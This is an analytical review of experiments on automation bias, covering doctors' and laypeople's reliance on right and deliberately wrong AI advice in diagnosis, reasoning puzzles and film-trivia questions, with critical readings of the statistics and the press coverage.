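In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, primary care physicians and medical students diagnosed 21 images of eardrums, first alone and then with diagnoses from an invented AI. The AI was right on 18 images and wrong on three. Those three images were harder, since participants did significantly worse on them even before seeing any advice, and the gap widened afterward. Without the first round, the researchers would have attributed the whole gap to the AI's wrong advice.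 Overall accuracy rose from 64% to 75% with the AI, despite the planted errors.

Wrong AI suggestions may change how carefully radiologists look at mammograms. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes a study that tracked readers' eyes. When the AI failed to flag a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% to 39%, and they looked at the case for less time. These missed cancers are omission errors, like those of Skitka's students. The fall may be partly because cancers that an AI misses are also harder for people to see.

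### Wound photographs with an unaided baseline

Kücking, Busch and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making*, also measured how people performed without advice. The 223 health professionals, including physicians and nurses, each made six decisions about photographs of wounds, 1,338 in total. Correct recommendations raised their accuracy above the unaided baseline, and wrong ones lowered it.

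The group had already used this format in an earlier paper, Kücking's *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support*. Participants first decided alone whether the wound in each of six images showed maceration, in which moisture softens and damages the skin. They then did the same task with an AI's recommendation beside each image. They knew that recommendations would appear but, unlike Skitka's students, were not warned that some could be wrong.

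Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) write in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, that correct advice in the 223-person study increased the probability of a right decision tenfold. That is possible only if people were right less than 10% of the time on their own, and even a guess on a yes-or-no question is right half the time. The figure probably refers to odds. Someone who is right 75% of the time has odds of 3 to 1, and ten times those odds is 30 to 1, or about 97%.

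Of the experiments on doctors described here, this one gives the most direct evidence that wrong advice does harm, because it compares the same large group's answers with and without assistance. Practice in the first round cannot explain the fall in scores, since it would have raised second-round scores if it had any benefit. However, the comparison assumes that the images with wrong recommendations were about as hard as the ones people judged alone.

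In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people interpreting X-rays gave answers before and after they saw an AI's heatmap and yes-or-no decision. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. Students' accuracy rose by 13.0 points when the AI was right and fell by 9.6 points when it was wrong.

By these numbers, the students would score higher on average with any AI that was right on more than about 42% of the X-rays. This calculation assumes that they would react the same way to a much worse AI, and it counts a missed injury and a false alarm as equally bad. It shows how a tool can often mislead people and still raise their average score.

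### Errors in a chatbot's diagnoses

A language model can give reasons for a diagnosis, unlike a BI-RADS category, which is a single number. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) used a randomised trial in Pakistan to test the effect of errors in this kind of advice. The 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

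Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients from written descriptions. The researchers randomly assigned 22 of them to receive ChatGPT-4o's recommendations unchanged. The other 22 received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The physicians did not have to use the recommendations and could also consult their usual reference sources.

According to the trial's registration, which MedPath reproduces, the errors were supposed to be subtle and clinically significant, but detectable by trained doctors. The trial therefore tried to avoid errors that even an ideal user would accept.

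Three physicians who did not know which group each participant was in scored the answers against a rubric covering the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. The group with error-free advice scored 84.9% on average and the group with flawed advice 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Participants' first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice, and the adjusted difference was 18.3 points (interval 10.0 to 26.6).

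These averages understate the effect of an individual error, because half of the treatment group's cases contained none. If the treatment group did as well as the control group on those three cases, its first-choice diagnosis was right in about 62% of the cases with errors, 29 points below the control group. This estimate is rough, since a physician who caught one error may have started to doubt good advice as well. It still suggests that the physicians usually reached the right diagnosis despite a planted error.

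About 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, a summary of the trial for practising doctors. The flawed advice could mislead only those who read it, so it probably affected them more than the group averages suggest.

Both groups diagnosed the same six patients, and physicians were randomly assigned to receive the flawed advice, so the difficulty of the cases cannot explain the result. But the control group also had ChatGPT's help, so the trial does not show whether physicians with flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone. In the trial that Sánchez cites, access to a model barely improved doctors' scores. If that was also true in Pakistan, most of the 14-point difference would be harm from the errors, but the two trials had different doctors and cases.

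Wrong advice still influenced the physicians after they had taken the course. Whether the course reduced their errors is unknown, because the trial had no untrained group for comparison. The result is also based on only three corrupted cases, and other errors might have been much easier or harder to catch.

### False risk estimates for doctors in training

Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, tested 20 radiology residents. Ten were in their first three years of training, and the other ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a rotation in breast imaging.

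ChatGPT-4 Turbo wrote reports on 15 invented patients, five with benign findings, five with intermediate findings and five with malignant findings. Each report included an AI's estimate of the cancer risk, as a percentage, and a short interpretation. Two radiologists checked every case and agreed on the correct answers. The residents read descriptions of scans but saw no images.

Every case had one version with a right estimate and another with a wrong estimate that was 33 to 80 percentage points away from it. The researchers randomly assigned each resident to one of two forms, and a case with the right estimate on one form had the wrong one on the other. Each resident saw a case only once. This design compares responses to the same case, so it avoids the differences in case difficulty that affect the mammogram experiment. The residents gave a BI-RADS category and chose what to do next, such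 as a biopsy or a return to annual screening.

| Residents | Answer | Correct with a right estimate | Correct with a wrong estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early-stage | BI-RADS category | 57.3% | 38.7% |
| Early-stage | Next step | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Advanced | BI-RADS category | 88.0% | 85.3% |
| Advanced | Next step | 90.7% | 89.3% |

Each percentage is based on 75 answers. Early-stage residents did worst on the malignant cases. They chose the correct next step in 23 of 25 answers when the estimate was right, but in only 12 of 25 when it was too low. Advanced residents were correct in 22 and 24 of 25 answers, respectively.

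Residents sometimes recognised the finding and still followed the wrong estimate. Among the answers with a correct category despite a wrong estimate, 19.4% had a next step that matched the AI's mistake. Answers with a wrong category and a correct next step made up 4.3%. Residents could apparently read the description correctly and then rely on the risk figure to decide whether the patient needed a biopsy. An experiment that recorded only the category would have missed these errors.

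Dusunceli Atman and colleagues counted automation bias whenever a resident's answer matched the wrong suggestion. The odds of this for advanced residents were 0.09 times those for early-stage residents (confidence interval 0.03 to about 0.3). The study had no round without advice, so the count includes any residents who would have made the same mistake alone. Some probably would have, because early-stage residents put only 44% of malignant cases in the correct category even when the suggestion was right.

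### How much the results agree

In all four main experiments, on mammograms, wounds, written cases and risk estimates, answers were worse when the advice was wrong. The mammogram experiment could not rule out differences in case difficulty, but the Pakistani trial and the study of residents could, and only the wound study had an unaided baseline. The experiments have different weaknesses, and it is unlikely that a different flaw produced the same result each time. The direction of the effect is therefore well supported.

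The size of the effect is much less certain. The 60-point gap on mammograms and the 14-point gap in Pakistan can't be used to compare how easily radiologists and general physicians are misled. The first compares mammograms with right and wrong suggestions, while the second compares two groups of doctors, one of which had errors in half of its cases. The doctors in Pakistan could also ignore the chatbot, while the radiologists saw a suggested category beside every scan.

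Sánchez reviewed the mammogram experiment, the Pakistani trial and other work, and concluded that evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or studies with limited designs, which do not establish how large or lasting the harm is. This conclusion is fair about the size of the harm but a little too skeptical that the effect exists, given how consistently it appears across study designs.

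### Whether experience protects

Experience helped in every experiment that compared experience levels, but by very different amounts. The very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study scored 37 points lower with wrong suggestions than with right ones. The advanced residents in the later study had far fewer years of practice, yet scored almost the same with either. Years of practice cannot explain this, so the difference between the tasks probably does.

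The radiologists had to interpret an image, which often leaves room for doubt between neighbouring categories. The residents read a report that already described the findings in words, with a risk figure that was wrong by at least 33 points, so the mistake would have been obvious to anyone who understood the description. Experience may protect doctors well against advice that contradicts clear evidence, but much less when the evidence is ambiguous.

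A small experiment on brain scans suggests that experience can help readers resist wrong AI advice even when it doesn't improve their unaided judgment. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in the arteries, in 20 cases, with and without an AI. Some of the AI's marks pointed to harmless features, such as an artery that splits and joins up again. Without the AI, the inexperienced group and the very experienced group each rated the scans with these false marks as unremarkable 19 times out of 30. With the AI, the inexperienced group did so only 7 times, while the very experienced group stayed at 19. The moderately experienced group fell from 18 to 14.

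The least experienced readers could therefore recognise a harmless scan as often as the experts, but deferred to the AI when it disagreed. They may have had less confidence in their own reading. With only nine readers, one or two unusual people could have produced the pattern, so the pattern needs testing with more readers. Researchers also cannot assign experience at random, and doctors who stay in a specialty for decades may differ from newcomers in other ways.

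The advanced residents resisted wrong estimates, but they also seem to have gained little from right ones, since their answers were almost equally accurate with both. Their ratings of the AI suggest that they formed their own view first and judged the estimate against it. On a five-point scale, their median confidence in the estimate was 5 when it was right and 1 when it was wrong, compared with 4 and 3 for early-stage residents.

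Dusunceli Atman and colleagues note that senior clinicians sometimes dismiss a correct alert because it conflicts with an impression they have already formed. Their experiment recorded only the residents' answers, so it could not show whether a doctor had reconsidered the case after seeing a strange estimate or had dismissed the estimate. Distinguishing the two would require cases in which the experienced doctor is wrong at first and the AI is right.

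## A chatbot secretly instructed to give wrong answers

In most of the medical experiments, advice appeared beside the case whether or not the doctor wanted it. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) let participants decide whether to ask a chatbot, as people do when they use one in ordinary life. They work at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School and ran three experiments with 1,372 people and 9,593 trials in total. They preregistered all three, meaning they filed their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting the data.

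Participants solved seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) contains a similar puzzle. A colony of bats doubles every day and takes 60 days to fill a cave. How many days does it take to fill half the cave? The answer is 59, because the colony doubles on the last day, but the answer that comes to mind is 30. Shaw and Nave reworded the standard puzzles because people who know the originals may remember the answers.

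Each puzzle came with a chat window connected to GPT-4o, which participants could use as much as they liked or ignore. The model had hidden instructions to answer any question about the puzzle on the screen with either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, and to add a short, confident explanation. It replied normally on any other subject. Shaw said in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on “Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial”* (2026) that people could have talked to it about Winston Churchill or Pokémon cards.

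The experiment randomized when the chatbot was wrong, so differences in difficulty cannot explain the results. The planted errors were also fair, since anyone could catch them with simple arithmetic.

### The first experiment

The first experiment had 359 participants in a university laboratory, 238 with a chatbot and 121 without. Those with the chatbot consulted it on 54.4% of the puzzles where it would be right and 52.8% of those where it would be wrong. When they consulted it, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time.

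People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with it solved 71.0% when it was set to give correct answers, about 25 points more. When it was set to give wrong answers, they solved 31.5%, about 14 points fewer than people without it, though the abstract gives the drop as 15. These scores include puzzles on which people never asked the chatbot anything.

The average of the two scores is about 51%, so people did better with a chatbot that was wrong half the time than without one. If they reacted the same way to a worse chatbot, it would still raise their average score if it was right on more than about 36% of the puzzles.

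With the chatbot, people's confidence rose by more than their scores. On average, people without the chatbot rated their confidence in their answers at 65.3 out of 100, and people with it rated theirs at 77.0. Those who happened to get more wrong advice were not reliably less confident.

### Thirty seconds per puzzle

The second experiment had 485 participants, most of them online and the rest in a laboratory. Participants could use the chatbot on every puzzle except one, which was placed at random and served as the unaided baseline. Shaw and Nave gave 228 people 30 seconds per puzzle and let the others take as long as they wanted. The researchers scored unfinished puzzles as wrong.

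Shaw and Nave expected the time limit to make people rely more on the chatbot. The limit lowered unaided accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%, but people did not consult the chatbot more often (on 49.9% of puzzles with the limit and 53.9% without it), perhaps because typing a question also takes time.

The researchers then separated the 315 people who consulted the chatbot at least twice from the 170 who consulted it once or never. With the time limit, the frequent users solved 71.3% of the puzzles when the chatbot was right, more than double the unaided rate, and 12.1% when it was wrong. Without the limit, they solved 80.0% and 20.4%. The people who rarely or never asked did about as well as people with no chatbot, solving 51.5% without the limit and 34.0% with it.

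### Payment and immediate feedback

In the third experiment, with 450 people online, one group earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer. This group also learned immediately after each puzzle whether their answer was right. The control group received neither the payment nor the feedback.

The paid group rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the control group, and followed correct advice slightly more often. The table compares these results with those of the other experiments. Its last column gives the signal-detection sensitivity for each pair of rates, where 0 means no ability to tell right advice from wrong.

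| Condition | Followed correct advice | Followed wrong advice | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 92.7% | 79.8% | 0.62 |
| Second, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 0.19 |
| Second, 30 seconds | 67.4% | 72.3% | −0.14 |
| Third, no payment or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 0.31 |
| Third, payment and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 1.22 |

In the first experiment, people followed right advice 13 points more often than wrong advice, so they told the two apart better than chance, but not well. Their odds of rejecting advice were about four times as high when it was wrong. In the other two experiments, the gap without payment or a time limit was only six to eight points. Under the time limit, people followed wrong advice slightly more often than right advice. This may be chance, or people in a hurry may have typed the tempting answer without taking in the chatbot's reply, and so matched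 its wrong advice by coincidence.

Payment and feedback together made people better at telling good advice from bad, and not because they became more suspicious of the chatbot in general. But Shaw and Nave tested the two only in combination, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Feedback gave people a reason to be careful, but it also showed those who copied a wrong answer that the chatbot made mistakes, which people in the other conditions could learn only by checking. Payment may do little by itself. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that wrong advice made people less willing to admit ignorance even when they had a financial incentive to be accurate.

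The higher rejection rate also gives too favourable a picture of what happened to people's scores, as the unaided baseline shows.

| Group | Unaided | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

The paid group solved more puzzles than the control group in every column. But with wrong advice, the control group scored 12 points below its unaided score, and the paid group scored 19 points below. The unaided scores come from one puzzle per person, so this difference could easily be chance. Still, there is no sign that payment and feedback reduced the harm. The paid group would have solved more puzzles alone, so it had more right answers to lose by following the chatbot.

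Participants' confidence did not help them find the errors either, since they were about equally confident whether the chatbot had been right or wrong. In this experiment, they rated their confidence in each answer separately, averaging 82.2 on puzzles with the chatbot and 77.5 on the puzzle without it.

### Why the press gives two figures

News reports differ on how often people followed the wrong advice. Futurism's *Alarming Study Finds That Most People Just Do What ChatGPT Tells Them* gives 79.8%, the rate in the first experiment alone. Ars Technica's *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* and the Brazilian magazine Exame's *Usuários de IA abrem mão do pensamento crítico e aceitam respostas erradas* (2026) both give 73.2%.

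The 73.2% comes from a pooled analysis of all three experiments and a small online repeat of the first, covering every puzzle on which someone consulted the chatbot and it gave a wrong answer. People rejected the advice and solved the puzzle in another 19.7% of these cases, and in the remaining 7.1% they rejected it but gave a different wrong answer.

The pooled figure is lower mainly because it includes the people given payment and feedback, who followed wrong advice much less often. The 79.8% figure is the better estimate for people with no special incentive or time limit, and the control group in the third experiment was almost the same, at 80.0%. For people with a time limit, the second experiment's results give 72.3%, while the pooled breakdown implies about 80%, possibly because the two treat unfinished puzzles differently.

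In the first experiment, people followed the chatbot's correct advice 93% of the time. Exame reports this figure as the share of users who believed the AI when it answered confidently, but the chatbot was just as confident when it was wrong.

### What optional consultation does to the numbers

The 73% and 80% figures count only the puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot. In the first experiment, people consulted it on 52.8% of the puzzles where it was set to be wrong and followed it on 79.8% of those, so they adopted its wrong answer on about 42% of such puzzles.

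Letting people choose when to consult the chatbot also creates a selection problem. If they asked only when they had no idea how to solve a puzzle, most of those who followed wrong advice would have failed anyway, and the 80% figure would be weak evidence of overreliance. Shaw and Nave did not ask for a first answer before the chatbot became available, so nobody can check whether a given person would have failed without it. However, the scores from the first experiment allow an indirect test.

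On the puzzles where the chatbot was set to be right, people with access to it scored 71.0%. They asked it about 54.4% of these puzzles and followed its advice 92.7% of the time, which accounts for about 50 of the 71 points. The other 21 points came from the 45.6% of puzzles on which they did not ask, so they solved about 45% of those alone. The group with no chatbot solved 45.8%. If people had saved the chatbot for puzzles that were too hard for them, they should have done much better on the rest. They seem to have often asked about puzzles that they had a reasonable chance of solving.

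The same data give a rough estimate of the harm on the puzzles where people asked the chatbot. Shaw and Nave assigned people to the two groups at random, so both groups should have done about equally well without a chatbot. Wrong advice lowered the score by 14.3 points across all puzzles, but people saw it on only 52.8% of them. Dividing 14.3 by 0.528 gives a fall of about 27 points on those puzzles. This assumes that having a chat window on the screen did not change people's answers on the other puzzles.

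In about 80 of every 100 cases where someone asked the chatbot and got a wrong answer, they adopted it. But the wrong advice reduced the number of right answers by only about 27 per 100 cases. In most of the other cases where people adopted the wrong answer, they would probably have got the puzzle wrong alone. Many would have given the same wrong answer, because the chatbot's errors were the tempting ones. Shaw said in the conference call that people taking this test generally give either the tempting answer or the right one. By this estimate, only about a third of the people who followed wrong advice were overrelying on the chatbot in the strict sense. The true share could be somewhat higher, because a few people may have spotted the chatbot's mistake and then solved a puzzle they would otherwise have missed.

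A loss of 27 points is still large for puzzles that people can check in a few seconds. But the experiment would have measured the loss directly if everyone had written down an answer before seeing the chat window.

### Who resisted the wrong answers

After the puzzles, participants filled in questionnaires on how much they trusted AI and how much they enjoyed effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. They also took a two-minute test of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems.

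In the first experiment, the odds of following wrong advice were about 3.5 times as high for people whose trust in AI was one standard deviation higher, and about a quarter as high for people who scored one standard deviation higher on the intelligence test. People with a higher need for cognition consulted the chatbot less, but when they did, they followed wrong advice about as often as others. In the second experiment, trust was the only one of the three that predicted how often people followed advice. In the pooled data, all three predicted who rejected wrong advice, and trust had the most consistent effect.

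People's trust in the chatbot may partly result from how they behaved in the experiment. They rated their trust after finishing the puzzles, and someone who had just relied on the chatbot for seven puzzles, usually without learning which answers were wrong, might well have rated it as trustworthy. The result for intelligence is easier to interpret, because people who can solve a puzzle can compare the advice with their own answer, as the advanced radiology residents could.

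Intelligence does not seem to explain who asked for help. In the second experiment, frequent and infrequent users of the chatbot scored almost the same on the test, at 6.12 and 6.16 out of 13, but the frequent users trusted AI more.

### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave call what they observed "cognitive surrender", which they define as adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny in place of one's own intuition and deliberation. They extend the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2) by adding System 3, which is reasoning done by an AI. They contrast surrender with cognitive offloading, where someone hands over part of a task, such as a long multiplication, but keeps control of the reasoning. They see automation bias as a set of specific errors in response to automated tools, and surrender as a broader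 habit of dependence.

The experiments measure something narrower than this definition. In the pooled analysis, Shaw and Nave counted a case as surrender if someone consulted the chatbot, got a wrong answer and submitted it, and as offloading if the person rejected the wrong answer and solved the puzzle. But someone who worked on the bat puzzle for a minute, arrived at 30 and then got the same answer from the chatbot counts as having surrendered, although the chatbot only confirmed her mistake. So does someone who read the chatbot's explanation carefully and failed to find the flaw. Ars Technica's headline about people abandoning logical thinking goes further than these answers can show, since a final answer does not show how much someone thought before giving it.

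Shaw and Nave's main effect size also reflects more than the harm from wrong answers. It compares 71.0% accuracy with a correct chatbot to 31.5% with a wrong one. The gap is 0.81 on Cohen's h, a standard scale for differences between proportions, and counts as large. But as Nave pointed out in the conference call, people would do better with right answers than with wrong ones even if they examined both carefully. He called the fall below the unaided score the key finding. That fall, from 45.8% to 31.5%, is about 0.3 on the same scale, between the conventional values for a small and a medium effect.

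Following wrong advice can also be rational. Shaw and Nave write that deferring to a statistically better system can be the best policy, and Nave told the conference call that when the AI is right, "it makes sense to surrender to it". Participants did not know that the researchers had made the chatbot wrong on half the puzzles, and they had little reason to suspect that it would fail on simple arithmetic. Someone in the first experiment who copied every reply would have averaged 50%, more than the 45.8% that people averaged alone. Someone who checked the arithmetic would have done much better, but checking takes effort, and these participants earned nothing extra for a right answer.

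That defence is weaker for the paid group in the third experiment. They could solve 64.2% of the puzzles alone, so copying a chatbot that was right half the time would have lowered their scores. They earned money for each right answer and found out at once when they had made a mistake. When they consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it 57.7% of the time. Some may have asked only about the puzzles they found hardest, and those who met a wrong answer early had not yet seen the chatbot fail. Even so, this is the best evidence in the three experiments that people accepted answers they were able to check and had reason to check.

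## Questions chosen because the AI gets them wrong

Researchers can look for questions that a model gets wrong on its own, instead of giving it hidden instructions to answer incorrectly, as Shaw and Nave did. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, a July 2026 preprint by Chiara Marcoccia, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro, took this approach, using questions about small visual details in films. Its five experiments included 3,132 people in total, all of whom could decline to answer any question.

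The six questions asked, for example, what colour the team wears in *Bend It Like Beckham*, what vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*, and how Agatha wears her hair in *The Grand Budapest Hotel*. Language models learn mostly from text, and few people write about such details, so a model tends to invent an answer. Step 3.5 Flash, a model from StepFun, got the questions wrong almost every time. For instance, it described Agatha's hair as finger waves or loose waves, but she wears a braid around her head.

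### Asking the AI or declining

In the first experiment, 314 people answered the questions online. One group worked alone, and the other could send any question to the AI before answering. People without the AI declined 36% of the questions, and people with it declined 6%.

The AI failed to reply to about 10% of requests in the first experiment, so Marcoccia and colleagues repeated it with 310 new people and stored replies. Anyone who asked for advice saw one of three replies the model had given to that question the first time. The share declined was 44% without the AI and 3% with it, a wider gap than in the first experiment.

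Two of the researchers read the responses and decided which ones counted as declining to answer. They included blank responses and random typing as well as "I don't know". Some of those counted as admitting ignorance may therefore have been skipping the question, and people in a hurry who had an AI's reply could copy it instead. This could explain part of the fall from 44% to 3%, though nothing suggests that it explains all of it.

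### Payment, penalties and unrequested advice

There was no penalty for a wrong answer in these two experiments, so people had little reason to decline to answer. In the other three, Marcoccia and colleagues used the same stored answers, but paid half of the participants 10 cents for each right answer, took away 10 cents for each wrong one, and gave nothing for declining.

In the first payment experiment, people also reported their confidence after each question. Those without the AI declined to answer much less often than before, perhaps because the confidence question encouraged them to guess. The next experiment left out that question and included a reminder of the payment rule with every question for the paid group. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared beside every question whether or not people wanted it.

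| Experiment | Declined without AI | Declined with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optional advice, live AI | 35.7% | 6.4% | – | – |
| Optional advice, stored answers | 43.6% | 2.6% | – | – |
| Confidence ratings, unpaid | 17.3% | 1.4% | 27.6% | 10.0% |
| Confidence ratings, paid | 21.1% | 1.8% | 33.4% | 17.3% |
| Payment reminders, unpaid | 31.7% | 1.7% | 27.8% | 10.5% |
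| Payment reminders, paid | 40.7% | 7.8% | 26.9% | 16.0% |
| Unrequested advice, unpaid | 34.5% | 1.2% | 27.1% | 7.2% |
| Unrequested advice, paid | 39.3% | 7.1% | 27.1% | 14.3% |

In every row, people almost never declined when they had the AI. Marcoccia and colleagues had preregistered the prediction that payment would make people decline more often and that access to the AI would weaken this effect. The data did not support the second part. Where payment did make people decline more often, the increase was a few percentage points with or without the AI.

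Payment had a clearer effect on how people used the advice. In the experiment with confidence ratings, paid participants consulted the AI on an average of 4.93 of the six questions, compared with 5.44 for unpaid participants. With reminders, the figures were 4.53 and 5.27. In the last experiment, participants could not avoid the advice, but paid ones still got twice as many answers right as unpaid ones, so some paid participants must have overridden it.

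They still did badly under the payment rule. A right answer earned as much as a wrong one lost, and declining a question neither earned nor lost money, so answering was worthwhile only with a better than even chance of being right. Based on the rates in the table, paid participants would have lost an average of 36 to 39 cents over six questions with the AI and 3 to 7 cents without it.

### Where the accuracy and confidence figures come from

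Marcoccia and colleagues report that people answered 27.5% of the questions correctly without the AI and 9.2% with it, averaged across the unpaid groups in the last three experiments. In the experiment with confidence ratings, confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 on a 100-point scale among unpaid participants and from 37.7 to 73.5 among paid participants. This is why the abstract says that confidence nearly doubled while the discussion says that it rose two and a half times.

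Press reports often merge these results. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* lists the drop in declined questions from 44% to 3% alongside the accuracy and confidence figures, as if all three came from the same people. In the experiment that measured confidence, the share of declined questions fell from 17% to 1%. The article also compares the 8% of questions that paid participants declined in one experiment with the 44% that unpaid participants declined in another, when it should compare the 8% with 41%. IBM Think's interview with Capraro applies the accuracy figures to all the experimental conditions, although those figures exclude the paid groups.

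The researchers' list of correct answers helps explain the accuracy figures. It accepts "a car" for Monica's vehicle, "white" or "red" for the team's uniform, and green, brown or blue for a cartoon turtle. Someone who had never seen the films could guess several of these. For the vehicle, the AI usually named a specific wrong model, such as a Fiat 500, so a person who would have written "a car" could lose the point by copying the AI's answer. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people gave up answers they knew or could have reached, but some of those answers were probably lucky guesses.

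The list also shows that the advice was not always wrong. One of the three stored answers about the turtle says it is green, and one of those about the uniform describes white shirts with dark blue trim. Someone who copied every stored answer would score about 11% if the researchers accepted "white" for the uniform, and about 6% if they rejected it because of the blue. Unpaid participants with the AI scored between 7% and 10.5%, as one would expect if they copied nearly every answer.

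### What the option to decline adds

In most experiments on overreliance, people must choose an answer. If someone has no idea, the researcher records a guess, which looks the same as a considered mistake. When people can decline, the researcher also learns how sure they have to be before they answer. Psychologists call this a metacognitive threshold because it depends on how people judge their own knowledge.

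In the unpaid groups of the experiment with payment reminders, people without the AI declined 31.7 of every 100 questions, got 27.8 right and got 40.5 wrong. People with the AI declined 1.7, got 10.5 right and got 87.8 wrong. The AI therefore added about 47 wrong answers per 100 questions, about 17 in place of right answers and 30 in place of refusals to answer. If the experiment had forced everyone to choose, people without the AI would have guessed on the questions they declined, mostly wrongly, and nearly all of those 30 extra errors would have disappeared from the comparison.

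For many decisions, a wrong answer is much worse than no answer. A nurse who doesn't know a dose can ask a colleague, but one who wrongly thinks she knows it will give the injection.

It is less clear that the AI lowered people's threshold for answering, as Marcoccia and colleagues suggest. A person may answer more often because she accepts weaker evidence or because she thinks she has stronger evidence, and the confidence ratings favour the second explanation. Paid participants with the AI were 73.5% confident on average, and at that level answering is the right choice under the payment rule, so their mistake was believing the advice. To find out whether the threshold also moved, the researchers would have to compare how often equally confident people declined to answer with and without the AI. Marcoccia and colleagues leave the mechanism open and list trust in the AI among the possible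 causes.

The meaning of "I don't know" also depends on what happens after people say it. In a 2015 experiment, about 100 people said whether they knew the answers to questions such as the capital of France. The University of Waterloo's *Access to the Internet makes us less willing to say we know* reports that people with internet access were about 5% more likely to say they did not know. Risko explains in *Access to the Internet influences our willingness to answer questions* that people with access had to look up every answer they said they did not know, so saying "I don't know" was how they got help. In the film experiments, people got help first and then decided whether to answer, so declining meant they still had doubts after seeing the AI's reply. The two results look opposite but are compatible, since in both cases people turned to the machine when they were unsure.

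### What experiments with only wrong advice cannot show

Two participants can give the same wrong answer for different reasons. Suppose neither has seen *Like a Cat on a Highway*, and both accept a chatbot's wrong answer that Monica drives a Fiat 500. One follows the AI blindly, copying whatever it tells her. The other has used chatbots for years, has found them right about most factual questions, and follows the sensible rule of accepting their answers unless something looks odd, which happened to fail here.

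When nearly all the advice is wrong, researchers can't tell a participant who accepts any advice from one who judges it but misses the errors. They could tell them apart by including right advice and varying how obvious the errors are. The first participant would then accept right and wrong advice equally often, while the second would accept right advice more often. Without enough right advice, researchers also can't measure appropriate reliance or calculate RAIR, which measures how often people correct a wrong first answer after right advice. Nor can they plot reliance against the AI's accuracy, because that accuracy hardly varies.

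Experiments that give only wrong advice can measure RSR, the share of right first answers that people keep, but Marcoccia and colleagues did not ask for first answers. Comparing people randomly assigned to work alone or with the AI gives a rough substitute. Unpaid people got 27.5% right alone and 9.2% right with the AI, so the AI reduced their right answers by about two-thirds.

The effect of payment is also hard to interpret when nearly all the advice is wrong. People who rely on the advice less will tend to score higher, whether they have spotted the errors or become suspicious of everything, so either could explain the paid groups' higher scores. Shaw and Nave could separate the two explanations because their chatbot was right half the time.

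Marcoccia and colleagues deliberately used AI advice that was usually wrong. They argue that it is usually rational to follow good advice, so if the AI had been reliable, a drop in independent judgment could have been an efficient division of labour. The AI's frequent errors, they write, rule out this explanation.

This shows that people were worse off with the AI, since they gave more answers and fewer of them were right. It doesn't show that delegating was unreasonable, because that depends on what people knew at the time. Participants didn't know that the researchers had picked questions this model fails, and they never saw the model's name. When the researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three got the question about Monica's vehicle wrong but were often right about the rest. A participant who was used to models like these had good reason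 to expect a useful answer.

Participants who knew the films had some chance of noticing the errors. One stored answer lists Monica Bellucci in the role of Monica, who is played by Paola Cortellesi. Another describes a pentagram on Agatha's neck, but her birthmark is on her face and is shaped like Mexico. Everyone else would have had to search online, and the researchers did not record whether anyone did.

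Capraro told IBM Think that the behaviour looked "less like integrating a second opinion and more like outsourcing the judgment altogether". The paper contrasts it with people's usual tendency to give human advisers too little weight. But the studies showing that tendency mostly ask people for an estimate before giving them advice, on questions where they have some view of their own, and the film experiments had no human adviser for comparison. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) compared AI and human advisers in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* In one of their experiments, people followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65%.

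Jones and colleagues also varied how often the AI was right, which helps show whether people follow it blindly. People answered 30 two-option reasoning questions, then discussed five of them with an AI that argued for an assigned answer. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer always, half the time or never. The fifth conversation tested how much people still relied on it.

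When people learned the right answer after each conversation, a consistently right AI persuaded them 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21%. When they did not, the figures were 38% and 48%, so they had not noticed which kind of AI they were talking to. Reliance started high and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes. People seem to trust the AI by default but can revise that trust, rather than being unable to doubt it. Participants in the film experiments had little evidence that would lead them to revise it.

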